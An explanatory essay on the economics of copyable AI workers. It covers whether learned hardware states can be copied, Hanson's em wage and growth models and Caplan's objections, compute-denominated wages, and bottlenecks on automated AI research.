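Living nerve cells are the only hardware whose learning nobody can currently copy. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip with electrodes. They used electrical signals to show the cells where the ball was in the video game Pong, and within minutes the cells began to play better than control groups. In 2025 the company started selling a similar machine for about $35,000, which keeps its cells alive for up to six months. A group at Indiana University used a small clump of brain tissue to tell eight speakers apart by their voices, with 78% accuracy after training.

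Such a machine stores what it learns in the connections between its cells. No instrument can read those connections and reproduce them in another dish, and they are lost when the cells die. Ororbia and Friston hope this kind of work will lead to sentient organoids, clumps of tissue that can feel. For now, these systems can do almost nothing that an employer would pay for.

### Could someone copy the learning anyway?

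An analog chip that had learned in place would be easier to copy than a dish of cells. Its owner could apply a voltage to one row of its resistor grid, keep the other rows at zero, and measure the current in each column. Each current divided by the voltage gives the conductance of one resistor, which stores one weight. Repeating this for each row of a thousand-by-thousand grid measures all million weights in a thousand steps. Random noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so averaging 100 readings cuts it tenfold. If each step takes a microsecond, reading the whole grid 100 times takes a tenth of a second.

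The owner could then write the values into a second chip, measure what it stored, correct the errors and repeat until the stored values were close to the originals. Some memories already use this kind of feedback when they write data. The devices can take only a limited number of corrections before they wear out.

The copy would still behave differently, because measured conductances leave out the resistance of the wires, the errors in the converters and every other quirk that the first chip had learned to use. *Hinton* (the gears to ascension, 2023), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, presents Hinton's central claim as being that a system that has learned to rely on its own errors will not work the same way if only its internal state is copied. The post also proposes a remedy, which is to scan the chip, write an approximate copy and then train the copy to match the original's outputs.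 This should give a better replica than starting the training from a blank chip.

Teaching an approximate copy should also be far quicker than training a chip from scratch. Suppose a chip can learn from a million tokens a second. Training a blank chip on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large language model, would take 116 days. DeepSeek taught its 32-billion-parameter student with about 800,000 worked answers. If an approximate copy needed only that much teaching, and each answer was 5,000 tokens long, the teaching would take a little over an hour.

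Even with the slow method, teaching a machine would cost less than raising a person. If the chip lasted five years, 116 days of teaching would use up about 6% of its life. The delay would be a greater problem, since leading models now have successors within months and every chip would have to be taught again for each one. If a blank chip learned from only 10,000 tokens a second, teaching it would take 32 years. Copying AI would then resemble raising children, but only if the hardware learned that slowly and nobody could read out what it had learned.

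Companies that want many copies have little reason to build hardware whose learning cannot be copied. Even a machine that used no energy would cut the cost of running a copy by only about a tenth, unless it was also much cheaper to make. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion expected the convenience of copying to outweigh the savings unless mortal machines cost several orders of magnitude less.

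Energy would matter much more if a shortage of power stations limited the number of AI workers. An AI workforce as large as the human one would need 5.6 terawatts if each worker ran on one H100-equivalent, but only 70 gigawatts if each ran on the 20 watts of a human brain. An owner who could get no more electricity might accept slow, imperfect copying in exchange for eighty times as many workers. But according to the LessWrong post, most of the energy saving comes from putting memory and arithmetic together. If so, analog chips that load their weights from a file could provide much of the saving without making copying slow and imperfect.

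### Why Hinton came to favour digital machines

Hinton had spent much of his career trying to make computers more like brains. At an October 2023 panel, transcribed by CBMM (2023), a brain-research centre at MIT, he said he had believed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better. That spring, while thinking about energy-saving analog computers, he suddenly realised that the digital systems he was trying to improve on might already be better than brains, and he no longer really believed it.

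One reason was that copies can pool their learning. Another was that digital models fit a lot of knowledge into few connections. In a television interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He took this as a sign that they had a better way of getting knowledge into their connections, and backpropagation is the obvious candidate.

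He also rejected the standard reply that people learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. Researchers had compared an MIT undergraduate, who already knew a great deal, with an untrained network. He said the difference is much smaller when they give a new task to a large trained model.

The argument from connections is the weaker part of his case. A chatbot knows more facts than a person because it has read more text than anyone could in a lifetime, and a brain also needs connections to see, walk and keep a body running. The argument from sharing does not depend on this comparison. Even if digital and analog machines learned equally well from each example, a thousand digital copies that pooled their experience would still learn far more than any one analog machine.

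Hinton thinks digital intelligence uses too much energy to have evolved, so people had to build it. On this view, what a brain learns dies with it because evolution had only a few watts to work with, and this mortality does not help the brain think.

He still saw one possible use for weights stored as conductances, which was to implement what he calls fast weights, the rapid, temporary changes that brains may make to their connections. Fast weights are inefficient on today's chips because each conversation would need its own set of weights. Analog hardware might make them practical. A copy of such a system would start without the temporary changes. If those changes came only from the conversation so far, the operator could recreate them, at least approximately, by feeding the copy the same text.

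## What happens to wages, growth and ownership if copying is cheap but hardware is scarce?

Companies benefit greatly from copying what a system has learned, so the typical AI worker will probably be a file that costs a few hundred dollars to duplicate, running on hardware that costs far more to build. Long before anyone could make such workers, the economist Robin Hanson worked out how they would affect wages and growth.

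### Hanson's copied lawyer

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that the first human-level machines would be uploads, which are simulations of particular people's brains. His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. When somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. The copy might even borrow the money for its hardware and repay it from its wages. She keeps agreeing as long as contract lawyers earn more than her minimum, and the growing supply of lawyers lowers the wage until it is close to the least that any upload in the trade will accept. Hanson expected the number of lawyers to rise, but many of the original lawyers to lose their jobs and a large share of those still working to be copies of one person.

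Today's AI systems draw no wage, so the minimum price of their work is the cost of hardware and electricity. Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage in each type of job must fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus each trained copy's share of the cost of training a worker for that job, plus whatever it takes to get two productive workers to compete. The training share is small when there are many copies.

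The competition term matters more. In 1994 Hanson pointed out that a family of copies might limit its own numbers and, like software companies, charge well above the cost of making another copy to recover the cost of its training.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) puts the argument into a standard growth model, in which output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, such as factories and education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines able to replace them. While such machines are too expensive, nobody buys them, and wages rise with output per person. Ordinary computers raise wages during this period because they make people more productive. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors buy them until they earn the same return as any other computer,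 and the wage becomes

*w* = (*i* + *d*) × *P*

where *i* is the interest rate, *d* is the rate at which computer prices fall, and *P* is the price of a computer. If *i* and *d* stay constant, human wages fall as fast as computer prices.

With computer prices halving every two years, Hanson's model economy grew 4.3% a year before machines could replace people and 45% a year afterwards. Computation per dollar now doubles about every 2.5 years, and his formula then gives about 37% for the second rate. The 45% and 37% rates are too high for a real economy because the model assumes that factories can make new machines instantly. Hanson also tried a version in which customers keep paying for some services that only people can provide. Output then doubled every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rose with it.

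### Caplan's objections

Hanson developed the scenario further in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls uploads "ems". Most ems in the book are temporary copies that exist for only one short task. The economist Bryan Caplan accepts much of the argument about pay. He wrote on Econlib that cheap machines able to do nearly everything people do would push wages down to subsistence level for humans and robots alike, though humans would still consume far more than that. His ten objections to the book, also on Econlib, mainly concern growth, motivation and property.

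Hanson estimated that an em economy would double its output every month. He noted that a 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days, suggesting that factories could copy themselves within weeks or months. He also extrapolated from the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, would get in the way, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In a further exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps. Caplan countered that faster growth runs into more obstacles, so overcoming a few is not enough.

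The chip industry's record suggests that both estimates are wrong. An economy that runs on chips could hardly double every month when an advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory. But the capacity of new AI chips has been doubling every nine months, and Binder estimated that a fully automated economy would double about every year, which is many times today's growth rate.

Caplan argued that owners would copy only docile workaholics, or would use pain to make the others work. Hanson thought threats were useful mainly for routine physical labour. Caplan countered that Stalin's nuclear scientists quickly produced a bomb while working in fear of execution.

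Hanson hoped that ordinary people would live off their investments, like retirees, in the em economy. Caplan pointed out that fast ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within that year would be about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

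### A bookkeeping market with invented numbers

Hanson's result describes where pay ends up, but scarce chips could keep it from getting there for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human bookkeepers supply 8 million hours of work a day and that employers always spend $320 million a day on bookkeeping, whatever the hourly rate. An AI does the job equally well for $2 an hour, including the cost of replacing its chips, and the bookkeepers have no other work to go to.

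| AI hours a day | Price of an hour, human or AI | Chip owners' margin per hour | Chip owners' total margin a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | none | none |
| 0.8 million | $36 | $34 | $27 million |
| 8 million | $20 | $18 | $144 million |
| 32 million | $8 | $6 | $192 million |
| 152 million | $2 | none | none |

When AI supplies a tenth as many hours as people do, the price barely falls and the chip owners keep about 94% of that price. As capacity grows, the price falls towards the running cost, and the bookkeepers' wage falls with it. In the last row, customers get 20 times as much bookkeeping as before for the same money.

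The owners' total margin is highest at about 28 million AI hours a day, when an hour sells for about $9. A single owner of all the chips would supply no more than that, but competing owners would keep adding chips because each new one still earns more than it costs to run. Bookkeepers would therefore earn more under a monopoly, though their customers would be worse off.

Real bookkeepers can change jobs. Someone who could earn $25 elsewhere would leave once the price fell below that, but would then compete with the people already working there.

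Real chips can also be switched between tasks, so the price of an hour of chip time depends on the least valuable work that still gets chips, and customers with more valuable work pay the same price. That helps explain why GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for a small fraction of an engineer's pay. On short tasks like these, the customer keeps most of the difference. OpenAI's agents, which do longer tasks, cost about as much as the cheapest engineers, so the seller and the chip owner may keep more of the difference on those tasks.

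How model developers and hardware suppliers divide the margin depends on which is easier to replace. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a developer can charge a high premium only for what open models cannot yet do. Chip designers and memory makers face much less competition, because rivals cannot copy a factory as easily as they can download a model.

### Wages measured in compute

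Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model a sudden advance that lets AI do a group of tasks for which no chips exist yet. The first chips earn their owners as much as the workers they replace would have earned. Wages then fall as more chips arrive, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs. Once chips do all of the tasks in the group, wages begin to rise again, because further automated output makes the remaining human work more valuable. Meanwhile, the return on chips falls to that of other investments.

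This recovery happens only if some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh also simulated full automation within five years and within 20. Output grew about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapsed as the last tasks were automated. They found that a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, though the economy would eventually lose almost all of its potential output.

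Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the economy after AI has learned to do every kind of work, at some cost in compute. The wage for a skill then settles at

wage = *A* × compute needed to replicate the work

where *A* is the value of the goods that one more unit of compute can produce. A worker who saves the economy one chip earns what that chip would have earned. At Amazon's construction and electricity costs, an H100-equivalent costs about $1.27 an hour to build and power. If it did one human workday a day, the rate suggested by OpenAI's agents, an hour of human-equivalent work would cost about $3.80. At Epoch AI's median estimate of 15 workers per chip, it would cost about 25 cents. Wages would approach these figures only when chips were plentiful enough to sell for what they cost to make.

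In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero as compute grows, because the number of people stays limited. He calculates this share by treating people's work as compute. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the world's 3.5 billion workers supply 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now in service supply about 1% of that. At the chip industry's recent growth rate, these chips would match the workforce in about five years, but at 30% growth a year they would take 17. Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's compute would move these dates by many years in either direction.

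Restrepo finds that total pay would still be higher than in a world without AI, because workers who could earn more by producing as before in a zone without AI would move there. Hanson's model gives the opposite result, with wages falling as computers get cheaper, because he assumed that each extra machine adds less output than the one before. In Restrepo's model, each extra machine adds the same amount.

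Restrepo admits that the argument weakens if production also needs scarce inputs such as land, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them with the AI economy. He adds that AI would help expand the supply of these inputs, and that wages and the returns to these inputs combined would still rise. Wages could fall even if that total rose, so workers who own no land might be worse off.

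Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less sure that workers would gain. They note that Restrepo compares his automated world with one that has no automation, whereas today's workers would start from partial automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

The speed at which wages adjust depends on whether hardware or software limits automation. If chips are scarce, workers in Restrepo's model move gradually out of each automated task and their pay changes smoothly. If chips are plentiful and software is the obstacle, firms automate a task as soon as a model can do it, and the pay of people with that skill can drop suddenly. Scarce hardware would therefore give workers time to adjust, which partly makes up for its owners' high margins.

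*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers whom AI can replace from those who make final goods that still need a person. During the transition in its model, the first group's wage equals the price of AI, while the second group's pay rises with total output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much compute as office work. In its simulation, labour's share of income settles near one half after AI takes over office work, then falls to zero once AI can do physical work too. The simulated dates mean little, because the model sets the world's yearly AI compute at what one H100 performs in about four months. The order, with office work automated before physical work, is more plausible, and Hanson guessed in 1994 that janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'.

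Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls, if output grows faster than wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that 10% more AI capital raises wages but lowers labour's share by about 1%.

### Who would own the income

If most income goes to compute, a household's standard of living depends on what it owns. In 1994, Hanson advised people to hold a wide range of assets and suggested they might sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. Somebody with a typical mix of investments could then stop working and still grow richer. He thought governments should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copies.

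This works only for people who already have assets, or whose government is willing to tax on their behalf. Restrepo proposes either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Thompson and colleagues think such transfers could become necessary if the shareholders of AI companies gained overwhelming political power, because workers might then no longer be paid what their work adds to output.

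### Why doubling the chips could quadruple output

In an ordinary economy, investors can buy more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less. Copyable workers remove that limit. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) models an economy that spends part of its savings on AI workers, each costing *c̄*, and the rest on other capital. If both wear out at the rate δ, the equations give a long-run growth rate of

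*g* = *s* × *A* × α^α × (1 − α)^(1 − α) / *c̄*^α − δ

where *s* is the share of output saved and α is labour's share. With α at 0.6, halving the cost of an AI worker raises growth, before wear, by about half. Growth is fast in this model, but it is steady.

In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI, argued that it would accelerate, because a developer trains a model once and can run any number of copies. Let *T* be the compute used for training, *I* the compute used for inference, and *f*(*T*, *I*) the output. They made two assumptions:

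- Twice the inference compute gives twice the output, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*.
- A developer can use *x* times less training compute and make up for it with *x*^*c* times more inference compute, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*^*c*).

The trade in the second assumption happens in practice. A developer can train a model for longer so that a smaller one does the job, or train it less and have it try each problem many times. Setting *x* equal to *T* turns the right-hand side into *f*(1, *I* × *T*^*c*), and the first assumption then gives

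*f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(1) × *I* × *T*^*c*

Output is therefore proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, so doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+*c*). Erdil and Besiroglu estimate *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, which makes the factor 4. If *c* were 0.5, the factor would be about 2.8.

They then imagined an economy that makes only chips and uses all of them to make more. With a stock of *K* chips, a fraction *q* of which do training,

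d*K*/d*t* = (1 − *q*) × *K* × *T*^*c* and d*T*/d*t* = *q* × *K*

Each doubling of *K* eventually doubles *T*, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^*c*. Starting from *T* = *K* = 1, with *c* = 1 and half the chips on training, the first doubling of *K* takes 1.05 units of time, the next 0.65, then 0.43 and 0.30. In the equations, *K* becomes infinite after about 3.14 units.

No real economy would do that, and Erdil and Besiroglu explain where the result stops holding. Developers can trade training against inference only over a few orders of magnitude. That limit alone does not end the acceleration, because growing both kinds of compute in step is enough to sustain it. But every task needs some minimum of compute. For example, no computer could produce an original token with much less than one FLOP. Beyond some amount of training, a model also stops getting better at a given task. The increasing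 returns therefore end after some number of doublings.

The chips in this model also never wear out and take no time to build, whereas real chips need factories that take years to reach full output. In the bookkeeping example, employers' total spending is fixed, so the price of the work falls as copies are added. At 152 million AI hours a day, another chip earns only enough to cover its cost. Investors would keep buying chips beyond that point only if the copies found new kinds of work to do.

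### Does twice as many copies mean twice the work?

In routine production, doubling the number of copies of a model roughly doubles output, because two copies can translate two different manuals as easily as one copy can translate one. Research is different, because making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that no number of engineers could make twice as productive in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, and some steps have to wait for others. He calls the means of dividing up such work parallelization technology. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is one example. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, extra copies keep their value. If it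 lags far behind, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate.

Copies of one model share its blind spots. Hanson expected in 1994 that this would put copies at a disadvantage in creative trades, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Extra copies of a model add less when they all fail on the same problems, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems on the first try. If it had a 20% chance on every problem, ten copies would together solve about 89% of them. If it had a 40% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, ten copies would solve about 50%, and a thousand would do no better. Developers could reduce this overlap by training copies to differ from one another, and Trammell thinks AI teams may eventually be more varied than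 human ones.

Work that still needs people sets another limit. If people must do a tenth of a project and AI does the rest instantly, the project finishes at most ten times as fast, however many copies work on it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones models AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. More copies improve only AI's productivity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as increasing the AI research done per chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do.

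Extra agents can also run out of easy discoveries. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR compare agents that improve an algorithm to robots picking apples. The robots quickly pick the apples within reach, so adding more robots of the same height yields few more. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements worth about a week of a professional's work.

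### Does compute limit AI research?

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the researchers, so with enough copies, all of them could end up waiting for test results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for signs of this in data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far a company shifts from staff to compute when staff become relatively more expensive. Extra researchers can make up for missing compute if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

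The answer depended on the measure of compute. With the raw amount, σ was 2.58, so researchers and compute were good substitutes. With the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 also conflict with the assumption, since they suggest that most of its research compute went to experiments.

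Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed for a similar reason. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest models, or whether small experiments predict the behavior of large models well enough. They also report estimates of *r*, which measures whether a growing AI workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, and the central estimates for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

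However, the uncertainty ranges for two of the three fields extend below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may overstate researchers' contribution by including gains that came from more chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. That would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The figure has been rising, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. But algorithms have historically improved alongside growth in compute, and they expect that shortages of power or capital may slow that growth.
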